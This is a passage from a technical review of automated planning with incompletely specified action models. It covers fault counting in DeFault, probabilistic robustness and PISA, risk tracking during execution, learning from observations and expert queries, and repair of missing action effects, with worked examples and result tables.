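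DeFault also saves work by ignoring sets of faults above a chosen size. With a limit of one, each formula becomes a list of single faults. The planner combines two formulas with "or" by merging their lists, and with "and" by keeping only the faults that appear in both. Ten thousand annotations allow at most ten thousand single faults, but about 50 million pairs. Leaving out sets of faults can only lower the count of failing completions, as Robertson recognises, although Weber and Bryce write that the limit over-approximates them. With a limit of one, DeFault would treat the three-action plan as failing in 24 completions, not 26.

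Giving single faults priority can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one plan fails only if one particular doubt is real, which happens in half of the completions. Another plan has three separate pairs of doubts and fails if both doubts in any pair are real. DeFault ranks the second plan higher because it has no single faults, but it fails in 37 of every 64 completions, or about 58%.

### How the formulas guide the search

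DeFault starts from the initial state and tries actions, extending the partial plan that looks closest to the goal. To estimate the distance, it solves an easier version of the remaining problem, in which actions delete no facts, and counts the actions in the solution. Fast Forward, the planner that Garland and Lesh used in their experiments, estimates distance the same way. When several actions could supply a fact in the easier problem, DeFault picks the one with the fewest recorded failures. It also uses failures to break ties between partial plans with equal estimates.

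So DeFault favours plans that fail in fewer completions but does not search for the plan that fails in the fewest. In informal experiments, Weber and Bryce found that giving failures priority over distance to the goal greatly limited the size of the problems the planner could solve. A count of failures doesn't indicate how many steps remain, so a planner that follows it can explore many safe partial plans without reaching the goal.

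### The offline tests

Weber and Bryce tested DeFault on four domains:

- **Pathways** involves chemical reactions in cells, many of which biologists do not fully understand.
- **Bridges** requires the agent to collect treasure from the corners of a grid. Some crossings may need a bridge, a troll may take all the treasure, and some corners may hold extra treasure.
- **PARC Printer** involves routing paper through a modular printer whose documentation does not fully specify which paper sizes each module accepts.
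- **Barter World** requires the agent to trade items while crossing a grid. An attempt to acquire an item may not work, and travel may require an item or cost the agent one.

Weber and Bryce added annotations at random, with probabilities from 0.25 to 1, so a problem could have up to ten thousand annotations. Each planner had 20 minutes per problem. The baseline was a version of DeFault that made the same optimistic assumptions but computed no failure explanations. They called one plan better than another if it succeeded in more completions, and they counted these exactly, whichever method had guided the search.

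| Version of DeFault | Problems solved | Better plan than baseline | Worse plan than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ignores incompleteness | 1,751 | | |
| Single faults | 1,075 | 629 | 155 |
| Sets of up to two faults | 1,081 | 619 | 161 |
| Sets of up to three faults | 1,056 | 594 | 161 |
| All failing completions | 1,005 | 512 | 123 |

When both versions solved a problem but their plans differed in quality, the version that counts single faults gave the better plan about 80% of the time. This comparison has to leave out at least 676 problems that only the baseline solved. If those counted as wins for the baseline, it would have far more than 155 wins.

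More precise reasoning about faults did not clearly improve the plans. Compared with considering only single faults, allowing pairs of faults gave a better plan 77 times and a worse one 79 times, while counting all failing completions gave a better plan 189 times and a worse one 208 times. One likely reason is that the search uses the formulas only to break ties and make choices within a rough estimate of the rest of the plan, so a more exact count need not improve the finished plan. Interactions between faults matter for judging a plan correctly, but these tests give little evidence that tracking them during the search leads to better plans.

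Considering incompleteness reduced the number of problems solved much more in some domains than in others. In Barter World, the single-fault version solved 394 problems to the baseline's 465, but in Pathways it solved only 175 to the baseline's 509. In his own tests, Robertson found that all versions produced plans of similar quality in Pathways, so the extra work there brought little benefit. He also tested a fifth domain, in which an agent may lose its way on a grid and has to find landmarks. There, neither the baseline nor the versions that count limited sets of faults could solve grids larger than 8 by 8, and he concludes that approximating the failures made the planner scale worse.

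### When the extra computation is worthwhile

The number of wins does not show how much better the winning plans were. A plan counts as a win whether it succeeds in one more completion or in twice as many. The counts also give all completions equal weight, although a modeller may think some much more plausible than others. Weber and Bryce placed the annotations at random, so the tests do not show how DeFault performs when the annotations reflect a real expert's doubts.

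If an agent can recover from a failed plan and try another with little loss, the baseline may be the better choice because it finds a plan for many more problems. For a rover that may not survive a failed drive, a plan that works only in the most favourable completion is of little use, and it is reasonable to spend 20 minutes looking for a safer one. An agent could also run the baseline first to secure a plan, then use the remaining time to look for one that fails in fewer completions.

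When Weber and Bryce translated their problems for POND, an existing planner that handles uncertainty with probabilities, it solved only 232 of them. Three years later, Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, presented PISA, a planner they built for annotated models. In most of the domains they tested, PISA found better plans in less time than an earlier planner, which Nguyen (2014), in *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models*, identifies as DeFault.

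## Measuring the probability that a plan succeeds

DeFault counts the completions in which a plan fails, so a far-fetched doubt matters as much as a likely one. Nguyen and colleagues weigh the completions instead. They define the robustness of a plan as the total probability of the completions in which the plan reaches its goal. For a plan $\pi$ and a model with $K$ annotations, whose completions are $D_1,\dots,D_{2^K}$,

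$$R(\pi)=\sum_{i\,:\,achieves(D_i,s_0,g,\pi)}\Pr(D_i)$$

The probability of a completion comes from the modeller's weights. If annotation $j$ has weight $w_j$, then

$$\Pr(D_i)=\prod_{j\text{ real in }D_i}w_j\;\prod_{j\text{ not real in }D_i}(1-w_j)$$

A plan that works in every completion has robustness 1, and a plan that works in none has robustness 0.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the definition with three facts and two actions. Only $p_2$ is true at the start, the goal is $p_3$, and the plan is $a_1$ followed by $a_2$.

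| Action | Known | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | adds $p_2$ and $p_3$ | needs $p_1$ |
| $a_2$ | needs $p_2$ | adds $p_3$, deletes $p_1$ |

Since $p_1$ is false, $a_1$ does nothing if it needs $p_1$. The plan can still succeed, because $a_2$ can run anyway and may supply $p_3$ itself. So the plan fails only if $a_1$ needs $p_1$ and $a_2$ does not add $p_3$. Whether $a_2$ deletes $p_1$ makes no difference, and the eight completions fall into four pairs:

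| $a_1$ needs $p_1$ | $a_2$ adds $p_3$ | Plan | Probability, equal weights | Probability if "needs $p_1$" has weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | works | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| yes | no | fails | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| no | yes | works | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| no | no | works | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The plan works in six of the eight completions, so its robustness is 3/4 if they are weighted equally. If the modeller thinks it 90% likely that $a_1$ needs $p_1$, the robustness drops to 0.55, because the two completions in which the plan fails then have more weight.

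### The badge and the door with weights

Suppose the building manager writes only two annotations, a 0.3 chance that unlocking the door cuts the power and a 0.1 chance that printing locks it again. The probabilities are invented for this example.

| Unlocking cuts the power | Printing relocks the door | Probability | Unlock, then print | Print, then unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.63 | works | works |
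| yes | no | 0.27 | fails | works |
| no | yes | 0.07 | fails | works |
| yes | yes | 0.03 | fails | works |

Unlocking first has robustness 0.63 and printing first has robustness 1.

A score of 1 does not guarantee that the plan will succeed. The manager wrote no annotation about the badge, so the planner assumes that unlocking cannot spoil the badge or keep it. Garland and Lesh's procedure would have flagged this danger.

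If the manager adds the missing doubt with weight $w$, printing first has robustness $1-w$. Unlocking first stays at 0.63, because the agent has no badge to lose when it unlocks the door. Printing first remains the better plan if $w$ is below 0.37.

### What happens after a failed action

Nguyen calculates robustness under both the lenient rule, where a failed action changes nothing, and the strict rule, where it makes the whole plan fail. In the example with $a_1$ and $a_2$, the strict rule lowers robustness from 3/4 to 1/2, or from 0.55 to 0.1 with the weight of 0.9.

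The two rules can also rank plans differently. Let the manager give the doubt about the lock keeping the badge a weight of 0.2, and consider printing a second badge at the end:

| Plan | Robustness, lenient rule | Robustness, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, print | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Print, unlock | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Print, unlock, print | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Under the lenient rule, the three-step plan fails if the lock keeps the badge and also cuts the power (probability 0.06), or if the power stays on and the second printing relocks the door (0.07). Under the strict rule, a power cut makes the plan fail even if the door is open and the agent still has its first badge. The extra step therefore makes success more likely under the lenient rule but less likely under the strict one. A plan's robustness is never higher under the strict rule than under the lenient rule.

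Nguyen and colleagues consider the strict rule much less useful in applications, but Nguyen writes in his dissertation that the choice depends on the situation, because a user may prefer to stop at the first failure and make a new plan. In that case, the strict figure is the right one for the original plan, since it is the probability that every step runs and the plan reaches the goal. Both figures measure the robustness of a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out without observing the results, so they don't account for an agent that could check whether it still had a badge and print a second one only if it needed to.

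### Trying the same action again

A weight of 0.3 on an effect means that the modeller thinks there is a 30% chance that the effect always follows the action and a 70% chance that it never does. For example, if she gives a weight of 0.3 to a robot lifting heavy containers, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot can lift them at all, not that it will succeed in three out of ten attempts.

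| | Fixed but unknown | Random at each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts one container in five attempts | 0.3 | $1-0.7^5\approx0.83$ |
| Lifts six containers, one attempt each | 0.3 | $0.3^6\approx0.0007$ |

If a robot's ability to lift heavy containers is fixed but unknown, retrying a failed lift doesn't help. But a plan that needs many lifts is much more likely to succeed than if each lift had an independent chance of failing, because a robot that can lift one heavy container can lift them all. A planner that treats the lifts as independent will waste steps on retries and underestimate the probability that plans with many lifts succeed.

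### Why exact robustness is hard to compute

The manager's two doubts affect the plan to unlock first through separate conditions, so its probability of success is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Multiplying doesn't give the right probability when one doubt matters at several points in a plan.

Suppose a lamp has three switches, each with an even chance of being able to turn it on. Taking a photograph needs light and turns the lamp off again. An agent that wants pictures of a painting and a statue presses switches 1 and 2, photographs the painting, presses switches 2 and 3, and photographs the statue. The first photograph needs switch 1 or 2 to work, and the second needs switch 2 or 3. Both succeed if switch 2 works, or if it fails but switches 1 and 3 both work, so the plan's robustness is $1/2+1/8=5/8$. Each photograph has probability $3/4$ of succeeding, but multiplying these probabilities would give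 $9/16$, which is too low because both photographs depend on switch 2.

Nguyen uses plans of this kind to prove that computing exact robustness is #P-complete. Given any list of conditions of the form "$x$ or $y$", he constructs a plan that succeeds in exactly the completions where every condition is true. Counting the ways to satisfy such a list is known to be #P-complete, so computing robustness is at least as hard. The result holds under both rules for failed actions.

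A program can write the conditions for success as a logical formula and pass it to a weighted model counter, which adds up the probabilities of all the cases that make the formula true. Model counters exploit whatever structure a formula has, but their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Moving the doubt from the actions to the state

To find robust plans, and not only assess them, Nguyen and colleagues translate the problem into one that planners could already handle. In conformant probabilistic planning, the agent is uncertain about the state and can observe nothing while it acts. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a required probability. The translation has three steps:

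1. For each annotation, add a hidden fact, such as "unlocking cuts the power". It is true or false from the start, and no action changes it.
2. Give each hidden fact the probability that the modeller assigned to the annotation. The agent now has $2^K$ possible initial states, one for each completion.
3. Let the effects of each action depend on the hidden facts. Unlocking opens the door and turns the power off if "unlocking cuts the power" is true, and only opens the door otherwise.

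The translation turns known preconditions into conditions on the effects, so an action changes nothing when they don't hold, as the lenient rule requires. A plan then has robustness of at least $\rho$ in the original problem exactly when it reaches the goal with probability at least $\rho$ in the translated one. To find the most robust plan, one can raise $\rho$ step by step until no plan qualifies.

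Because a hidden fact never changes, every use of an action turns out the same way, so the translation preserves the difference between a fixed effect and a random one. However, the translation grows exponentially with the number of annotations on an action, since an action with $k$ annotations needs $2^k$ conditional effects. The gripper that might need balls to be light and might dirty them needs four, while an action with ten annotations needs 1,024. The strict rule needs more conditional effects to send the agent to a dead end whenever a precondition is false.

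### Robustness bought with longer plans

Nguyen and colleagues ran Domshlak and Hoffmann's planner, Probabilistic-FF, on translated problems with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. In their Logistics domain, robots in each of two cities load three heavy containers onto a truck bound for the other city. The robots come from several manufacturers, and each manufacturer's robots have a 0.7 chance of being unable to load heavy containers. A plan that uses robots from $k$ manufacturers therefore has a robustness of $1-0.7^k$.

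In the Satellite domain, satellites take pictures with instruments whose lenses come from several materials, and a faulty material ruins every picture taken through it. The materials' weights range from 0.25 to 0.45. The results make sense only if these weights are the probabilities that the materials are sound, although the paper describes them as probabilities of a fault. For example, with a single material of weight 0.25, no plan reached a robustness of 0.3, but a plan could have reached 0.75 if the weight were the probability of a fault.

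| Required robustness | Logistics, five manufacturers | Satellite, four materials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48 actions, 246 seconds | 10 actions, 0.2 seconds |
| 0.4 | 66 actions, 551 seconds | 10 actions, 0.2 seconds |
| 0.5 | 66 actions, 551 seconds | 37 actions, 79 seconds |
| 0.6 | 66 actions, 551 seconds | 37 actions, 94 seconds |
| 0.7 | 66 actions, 552 seconds | 53 actions, 462 seconds |
| 0.8 | 66 actions, 551 seconds | no such plan exists |
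| 0.9 | no such plan exists | no such plan exists |

More robust plans are longer because the agent has to fetch robots from other manufacturers or calibrate instruments made of other materials. But some of the extra steps are unnecessary. The Logistics plan for the 0.4 threshold uses all five manufacturers. Nguyen and colleagues remark that three would be enough, but two already give 0.51. They suspect the cause is how Probabilistic-FF simplifies conditional effects when it estimates the distance to the goal. The translation also ignores action costs, so it doesn't penalize unnecessary backups.

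The search also takes longer when more of the action model is uncertain. With five materials instead of four, Probabilistic-FF found no Satellite plan with at least a 0.7 probability of success in the time allowed, although one exists.

Both domains contain obvious backups, since a robot from another manufacturer can always attempt the same task. Nguyen and colleagues report in the 2011 version of the paper that the method did worse when they added annotations at random to four standard domains. The planner then had fewer opportunities to make a partial plan safer and had difficulty reaching the required robustness in time. How well the method works on a real model would depend on whether there is another way to do what an uncertain action might fail to do.

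To decide whether a longer plan is worth having, someone must also say how bad failure is. Nguyen proposes charging the cost $V$ of the plan if it succeeds and a penalty $M$ if it fails, so that the expected cost is

$$R(\pi)\,V(\pi)+(1-R(\pi))\,M$$

The three-step badge plan has robustness 0.87, and the two-step plan has robustness 0.80. If each action costs one unit, the second printing is worthwhile if failure costs more than about 14 units. It probably isn't worthwhile for a visitor who can ask at the front desk.

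### PISA: bounds instead of exact counts

Translation worked only for small problems. Nguyen and Kambhampati replaced it with PISA, a planner that works with the annotations directly and uses quickly computed lower and upper bounds on robustness.

PISA first writes the conditions for a plan's success as a list of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of several favourable possibilities holds. It then gets a lower bound by multiplying the clauses' probabilities as if they were independent. For the photography plan, this gives the rejected figure of 9/16. The product is never too high, because satisfying one clause never makes another less likely. For example, if the agent has photographed the painting, switch 2 is more likely to be sound, so the agent is more likely to photograph the statue too.

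For the upper bound, PISA divides the clauses into groups so that no two groups share a doubt, then multiplies the probabilities of the least probable clause in each group. The two photography clauses share switch 2, so they form one group and the upper bound is 3/4. The true value of 5/8 lies between the two bounds. When no clauses share a doubt, as in the plan to unlock first, both bounds equal the exact robustness.

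PISA starts with a robustness threshold of zero. Each time it finds a plan that exceeds the threshold, it raises the threshold to that plan's robustness. To evaluate a partial plan, PISA builds a rough completion that ignores delete effects, as Fast Forward does. But it also adds actions that raise the lower bound, even if the completion already reaches the goal. To save computation, PISA calculates a finished plan's exact robustness only if the upper bound exceeds the threshold.

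These bounds are valid only under the strict rule, which Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do had found less helpful a year earlier. PISA is much faster than the translation, but because it relies on this rule, it does not account for a backup step that makes up for a failed action.

Nguyen compared PISA with DeFault on five domains, with up to 2,150 problems in each and a 15-minute limit. The comparison set all weights to one half, the only setting DeFault accepts.

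| Domain | PISA's plan more robust | Equally robust | DeFault's plan more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freecell | 55.8% | 5.2% | 39% |
| Parcprinter | 61.1% | 3.9% | 35% |
| Rover | 45.8% | 7.2% | 47% |
| Satellite | 46.1% | 13.9% | 40% |
| Zenotravel | 56.4% | 22.1% | 21.5% |

PISA did better than DeFault in four domains and slightly worse in Rover. It was faster in 793 of the 942 cases where the two planners found equally robust plans. Nguyen also reports that PISA's plans were on average 8,070 times as robust as DeFault's in Freecell and 1.78 times as robust in Rover. The Freecell figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a few very large ratios can dominate an average. If one plan depends on thirteen more uncertainties than another, each with an even chance of making it fail, the ratio is 8,192, even though both plans may be almost certain to fail.

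A more telling test compared PISA with a version that ignored the annotations only when sketching how to complete a plan. In five domains, the full version found better plans for 61% to 84% of the problems and worse ones for at most 8.3%. In Freecell and Parcprinter, it did worse on about half of the problems and better on about one in eight. Using the annotations during the search therefore usually improves the plan, but not in every domain. Replacing the lower bound with exact counting gave poor results in every domain because the counting took up most of the time.

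Nguyen and colleagues later extended PISA to CPISA, which also uses records of plans that worked. The planner can discard any completion in which a recorded success would have failed, because that completion cannot be the true model. In the badge example with its two original doubts, suppose a record shows that somebody unlocked first, then printed, and ended up with both a badge and an open door. This record would eliminate three of the four completions and raise the robustness of unlocking first from 0.63 to 1. The most robust plans leave the least informative records. For example, a record of somebody printing first would eliminate nothing, because that plan works in all four completions.

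Sreedharan (2016), in *An Investigation of Topics in Model-Lite Planning and Multi-Agent Planning*, wanted to spare the modeller the work of finding the right annotations. The modeller can mark every candidate fact as possible and use recorded plans to rule out the wrong ones. Sreedharan reports that CPISA finds more robust plans than PISA from the same annotated model, and that it does better than RIM, a program that refines a model using recorded plans, when few such plans are available.

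### Doubts that share a cause

Multiplying the weights assumes that the annotations are independent. This may cause only a small error when a plan needs several things to all go right. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the robustness of unlocking first is 0.6 if the two faults never occur together. It is 0.7 if printing relocks the door only in buildings where unlocking cuts the power. These are the lowest and highest possible values, so the 0.63 obtained by assuming independence is off by at most 0.07.

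Assuming independence, however, can overstate the robustness of long plans with many backups, which a search for robustness tends to produce. In the Logistics domain, a plan that can use robots from five manufacturers has a robustness of 0.83 if their faults are unrelated. But if all five buy their grippers from one supplier, the true figure could be as low as 0.3, in which case the robots from the other four manufacturers add nothing.

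### Where the weights come from

In these experiments, the experimenters either chose the weights themselves or set them all to one half, so none of the experiments compares a modeller's weights with how often such effects are real. Robustness is therefore better evidence for preferring one plan to another than for expecting a plan with a robustness of 0.63 to succeed 63% of the time.

Fortunately, a preference may not need exact weights. If the annotations are independent, the robustness of a plan changes in a straight line with any one weight:

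$$R(\pi)=w\,R_{real}(\pi)+(1-w)\,R_{unreal}(\pi)$$

Here $R_{real}$ is the robustness if the doubt is certainly real, and $R_{unreal}$ is the robustness if it is certainly not. A program can compute both and find the weight at which two plans are equally good, which was 0.37 for the badge. The manager may not know whether the chance that the lock keeps badges is 0.1 or 0.2, but she can still choose a plan if she is quite sure that the chance is less than one in three.

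### Planning for the worst case

Someone who distrusts the weights could choose the plan with the best worst-case outcome, but this rule rarely helps when applied directly to completions. Once the manager accepts that the lock might keep the badge, both orders fail in some completion, so their worst cases are the same. Almost any plan also fails in some completion when the model has many uncertain details.

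Research on Markov decision processes (MDPs) offers a milder version. An MDP gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Nguyen traces work on MDPs with imprecise probabilities, where the modeller may give a range instead of a single number, back to Satia and Lave in 1973. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most of this work looks for the best policy assuming the probabilities take the values worst for the agent. Much of it treats each state as an indivisible unit, which is impractical for a building described by 200 facts, because it has $2^{200}$ states. An MDP also draws a new outcome at each attempt, so retrying an action helps, whereas it would not help against a fixed fault.

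Annotations can still be given ranges instead of exact weights. Suppose the manager puts the chance that unlocking cuts the power between 0.1 and 0.5, the chance that printing relocks the door between 0 and 0.2, and the chance that the lock keeps the badge between 0.1 and 0.4. Unlocking first then has a robustness between 0.4 and 0.9, and printing first has a robustness between 0.6 and 0.9. These ranges are enough for a cautious agent to choose printing first.

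But this rule penalises actions for being poorly understood as well as for being dangerous. If the manager knew less about the lock and widened the range for the badge to 0–0.65, the worst case for printing first would fall to 0.35 and the agent would switch to unlocking first. At the midpoints of her ranges, printing first would still be the better plan, with a 0.675 probability of success against 0.63. An agent that always plans for the worst case will tend to avoid actions that nobody has studied, including harmless ones.

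## Updating and repairing the model while acting

An agent that has been acting for some time can use sensor readings and a record of its actions as well as its action model, but each incompletely described action has made it less sure of the state. Garland and Lesh's second 2002 paper extends their method to such an agent. In their example, the agent knew the whole state at the start, has since taken 1,000 actions, and can now reach a new goal through either of two actions, each with one precondition. Action 997 was the last to supply the first precondition, and action 992 was the last to supply the second. Other things being equal, relying on the first is safer, because fewer later actions could have undone it. But the second may be safer if the agent knows that actions 993 to 1,000 did not undo the second, or if action 997 needed a fact that action 902 supplied, since any of the 94 actions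 in between could have removed that fact and stopped action 997 from working.

### Risks attached to facts

To keep track of all this, the agent stores a list of risks with each fact it believes. It updates the lists after every action:

1. Each listed effect of the action gets a new list, made up of the risks of the action's preconditions and an open precondition for the action itself, unless the modeller has declared its preconditions complete.
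2. Every other fact gains a possible clobbering by the action, unless a completeness statement rules this out.
3. If a sensor reports whether a fact is true or false, the agent empties that fact's list.

To judge a plan, the agent continues the updates through the planned actions and collects the risks of the goal facts. It doesn't need to store its history, because the lists already contain the information it needs. If no sensor has reported on a precondition and no action or event has supplied it, the agent records a new type of risk, an unknown precondition.

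The modeller can treat events the agent did not cause like actions and write completeness statements about them, for example that rain wets a robot's gripper but not its internal circuits. A clock tick can also count as an event with no listed effects, so that facts accumulate risks the longer they go unchecked.

Garland and Lesh illustrate the method with three plans, written in letters. They fit the agent that takes a key, opens a cupboard, takes out paper and prints a badge. Suppose it saw that the power was on just before it took the key, and now holds the paper. It has three options:

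- It can print immediately.
- It can first reset the circuit breaker, which ensures that the power is on but might ruin the paper.
- It can first start a generator, which has no unlisted effects but needs the key. The agent may have lost the key while opening the cupboard or taking the paper.

The table gives the number of open preconditions and possible clobberings for each plan.

| Sensor reading since then | Print now | Reset breaker, print | Start generator, print |
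|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 open, 3 clobberings | 5 open, 1 clobbering | 5 open, 2 clobberings |
| The power is on | 4 open | 5 open, 1 clobbering | 5 open, 2 clobberings |
| The agent has the key | 4 open, 3 clobberings | 5 open, 1 clobbering | 5 open |

If both types of risk have equal weight, each plan is the best choice in one row. Without a reading, the agent should reset the breaker. If it sees that the power is on, it should print. If it sees only that it still has the key, it should start the generator, even though printing doesn't need a key. Garland and Lesh therefore recommend choosing again among the candidate plans after every observation. They suggest making new plans, which takes more work, when an observation differs from what the agent expected.

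The second paper reports no new experiments. Its method corrects the agent's beliefs about the state but not its action model. If the agent unlocks the door and sees the power go off, it knows that the power is off, but its description of unlocking stays the same.

Suppose a sensor shows that a fact was false just before an action and true just after it. Garland and Lesh point out that an agent can then conclude that the action worked and that all its preconditions were true, but only if an action with a false precondition changes nothing. They leave this inference to later work.

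### What Goalie learns from one action

*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* makes that assumption. Its agent, Goalie, gets its plans from DeFault. Goalie observes the complete state after each action and uses these observations to work out which of the modeller's annotations are correct.

If the state changes, the action must have worked, and Goalie can draw these conclusions:

- A possible precondition that was false beforehand is not a precondition.
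- A possible add effect is real if the fact went from false to true, and not real if the fact stayed false.
- A possible delete effect is real if the fact went from true to false, and not real if the fact stayed true.

The building manager is unsure whether unlocking the door needs a badge, keeps the badge or cuts the power. An agent without a badge unlocks the door while the power is on, and the door opens. Goalie can then rule out the badge requirement and observe whether unlocking cuts the power. The attempt doesn't show whether the lock keeps badges, because the agent had no badge.

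If nothing changes, Goalie may not be able to tell whether the action failed. Suppose the door was already unlocked and the agent, still without a badge, tries to unlock it again. Either the lock needs a badge and the action failed, or the action worked and had no visible effect. In the second case, the lock needs no badge and does not cut the power. Goalie records both possibilities in one formula, where $fail$ means that an action in the current plan has failed:

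$$\big(fail\wedge\widetilde{pre}(unlock,badge)\big)\vee\big(\neg\widetilde{pre}(unlock,badge)\wedge\neg\widetilde{del}(unlock,power)\big)$$

If Goalie later learns that the lock needs no badge, only the second possibility remains. Goalie can then conclude, without trying the lock again, that unlocking leaves the power on.

The published rule is sometimes more cautious than necessary. If the door was locked and stays locked, a known effect has failed to appear, so the action cannot have worked. But the rule checks only the doubtful effects, so it still allows for both success and failure.

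Goalie takes the next action in its plan as long as that action might work, even if it has determined that a later one will fail, because trying actions is its only way of learning about them. It makes a new plan when the next action is certain to fail or when it infers that an earlier action failed. It turns each annotation it has settled into an ordinary entry or removes it from the model, and leaves the others unchanged.

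These conclusions are permanent, which is reasonable only if nothing else changes the world. If a colleague trips the circuit breaker just as the door opens, Goalie will record that unlocking cuts the power. A later attempt that leaves the power on would then contradict its formula.

Weber and Bryce tested Goalie on their four domains, using either the version of DeFault that counts single faults or the baseline that ignores incompleteness. On problems that took around a hundred actions, the agent that counted faults needed fewer actions and tended to fail and replan less often. Neither version was clearly faster on problems that took less than ten seconds. On longer ones, the baseline was up to ten times as fast, though it was slower on several difficult problems. Counting faults therefore suits an agent whose actions are slow or expensive compared with its computing time.

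The average times in Weber's thesis show the opposite. The agent that counted faults was faster in 13 of the 14 settings with results for both versions, but it solved fewer problems in nine of them. The averages probably cover only solved problems, so the agent may seem faster partly because the hard ones are left out. The baseline needed 0.9 to 1.2 times as many actions as the fault-counting agent, a small difference.

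### Asking an expert

An agent can also ask someone how an action works, choosing its questions from the failure explanation of its current plan. If the agent plans to print first, the only one of the manager's three doubts worth asking about is whether the lock keeps badges. If the lock does keep them, the agent has to make another plan, and the other two doubts become relevant.

Weber's agent continues asking and replanning until it has a plan that is certain to succeed. To decide which question comes first, it can score each doubt by the minimal sets of faults that contain it:

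$$score(f)=\sum_{\delta\,:\,f\in\delta}\frac{1}{|\delta|^2}$$

Here $|\delta|$ is the number of faults in the set $\delta$. In DeFault's three-action example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ can each make the plan fail alone and score 1, $f_4$ and $f_5$ can do so only together and score 1/4, and $f_3$ scores 0. Asking about $f_1$ or $f_2$ first helps the agent discover a bad plan quickly, since one unfavourable answer rules it out.

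Weber compared this strategy with asking nothing and with asking about every annotation before planning. The table adds up the problems solved in each domain and gives the range of the average number of questions per problem.

| Domain | No questions | Highest score first | Every annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 690 solved | 854 solved, 2–17 questions | 915 solved, 58–114 questions |
| Pathways | 281 solved | 459 solved, 1–10 questions | 558 solved, 29–104 questions |
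| PARC Printer | 43 solved | 416 solved, 3–18 questions | 602 solved, 36–145 questions |
| Barter World | 584 solved | 744 solved, 4–18 questions | 787 solved, 173–233 questions |

A few well-chosen questions helped a great deal, but asking about everything solved at least as many problems in all 16 settings and was at least as fast. Once the agent had every answer, its model was complete, and ordinary planning took less than a second on average. These results contradict the thesis's abstract, which claims that choosing questions by their relevance to the plan gives higher success rates and lower planning time than asking many questions.

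Those times don't include the time the expert spends answering questions. In the Barter World setting with the fewest annotations, asking the expert about everything took 233 questions, while choosing questions by score took fewer than four. If each answer takes ten seconds, the expert would spend 39 minutes with the first method and 37 seconds with the second.

Weber also tried choosing the question whose answer should leave the least uncertainty about whether the plan fails. This method needed about as many questions and took much longer, because the agent has to replan for each hypothetical answer. Using rough plans that ignore delete effects made the method 5 to 55 times faster and hardly changed the number of questions.

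In these tests, a simulator answered every question correctly. But a manager who annotated the lock because she doesn't know how it works can't say whether it keeps badges, so she would have to call the locksmith or try the lock.

### When a doubtful action is worth trying

An agent that chooses plans by counting risks tends to avoid actions with incomplete descriptions, so it may never find out that some of them are harmless. Garland and Lesh recognise that an agent that also learns has to balance doing well now against doing well later.

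Goalie doesn't choose actions in order to learn from them. Suppose it always prints a badge before going to the door. Trying an action while a possible precondition already holds can't show whether the action requires it, so Goalie will never learn whether the lock needs a badge. This matters if the printer is broken and the agent only has to open the door.

Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, calculate when a test is worth its cost. They simulate devices with two stages, each of which accepts some combinations of four settings according to a hidden rule. The controller starts with an incorrect rule, and after six observations of each stage, several corrected rules remain possible. For each task, it can try a combination of settings for each stage or use a backup that always works but costs 8 units. It can also pay for a test first.

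In one task, the backup looked cheapest. The controller gave a probability of 0.278 that the second stage would accept a certain combination. If so, the expected cost of the task would fall to 3.41, and otherwise it would stay at 8. With a test price of 1, the test was worth

$$8-(0.278\times3.41+0.722\times8)-1\approx0.28$$

The controller ran the test and the stage accepted the combination, so the total cost was 4.25. If the stage had rejected it, the cost would have been 9. A test is useful only if its result could change which choice is best, so an agent can leave many doubts unsettled.

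On single tasks, the advantage of testing could disappear when resetting and preparing the device counted toward the total cost. Testing could become worthwhile again when the controller used the same device for many tasks, since one result then helped with all of them. But the controller also learned from its ordinary work. A controller that gave every possible correction equal weight and ran no tests had a lower total cost than one that gave a language model's correction half the weight and ran the tests that looked most valuable.

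These results come from 24 artificial devices. The guaranteed backup limits the consequences of a failure, but a rover that gets stuck has no such backup.

### Gaps that no annotation covers

Goalie can resolve only the uncertainties that the modeller has marked. If the manager forgot to mark that unlocking the door might cut the power, and the power goes off, Goalie detects the change and replans from the new state. But its formula has no symbol for this effect, so it may choose the same plan again. It also can't correct a wrong entry, such as a listed precondition that isn't needed to unlock the door.

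Research on model repair does not assume that the modeller has marked the right places as incomplete. A repair program changes the listed preconditions and effects until the model fits some piece of evidence. In *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023), the evidence is a problem that the planner cannot solve but that the problem's author believes is solvable.

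In their example, a robot barman has an action for cleaning a glass, but the modeller forgot to list "the glass is clean" as its effect. No plan can then use the same glass twice. Declaring the glass clean at the start doesn't help, because it gets dirty again.

Gragera and colleagues turn the repair into a planning problem of its own. After each ordinary action, the planner may take special actions that give it a missing effect:

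1. The planner applies the ordinary action, here cleaning the glass.
2. It may choose a type of fact, such as "clean", and attach it to the action as a new effect, at a cost.
3. It decides whether the effect makes the fact true or false, and which of the objects involved in the action it concerns. Making a fact false costs extra, because the planner could otherwise remove an obstacle by declaring it gone.
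4. It closes the action. Later uses of the action can apply the same repair to other objects, but the planner can't attach further types of fact to it.

A solution reaches the goal and lists the effects the planner had to add. The planner tries to keep the total cost of these effects low. Gragera and colleagues report that the method can repair incomplete models effectively.

Unlike DeFault, the procedure can propose effects that no modeller has marked as possible. But it is hard to tell from an unsolvable problem which effect is missing. Suppose the power is off at the start of the badge example. The planner could add that unlocking switches the power on, or that unlocking produces a badge. Each repair adds one effect, and the second gives a shorter plan, but both are wrong if nothing in the building can restore the power.

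This method can repair an omission only if it makes a problem unsolvable. Leaving out a precondition or a harmful side effect usually makes the model accept plans that will fail. The planner can find a solution using the manager's model, which omits the power cut, so the program would not look for an error.

### Repairing a model with plans that worked or failed

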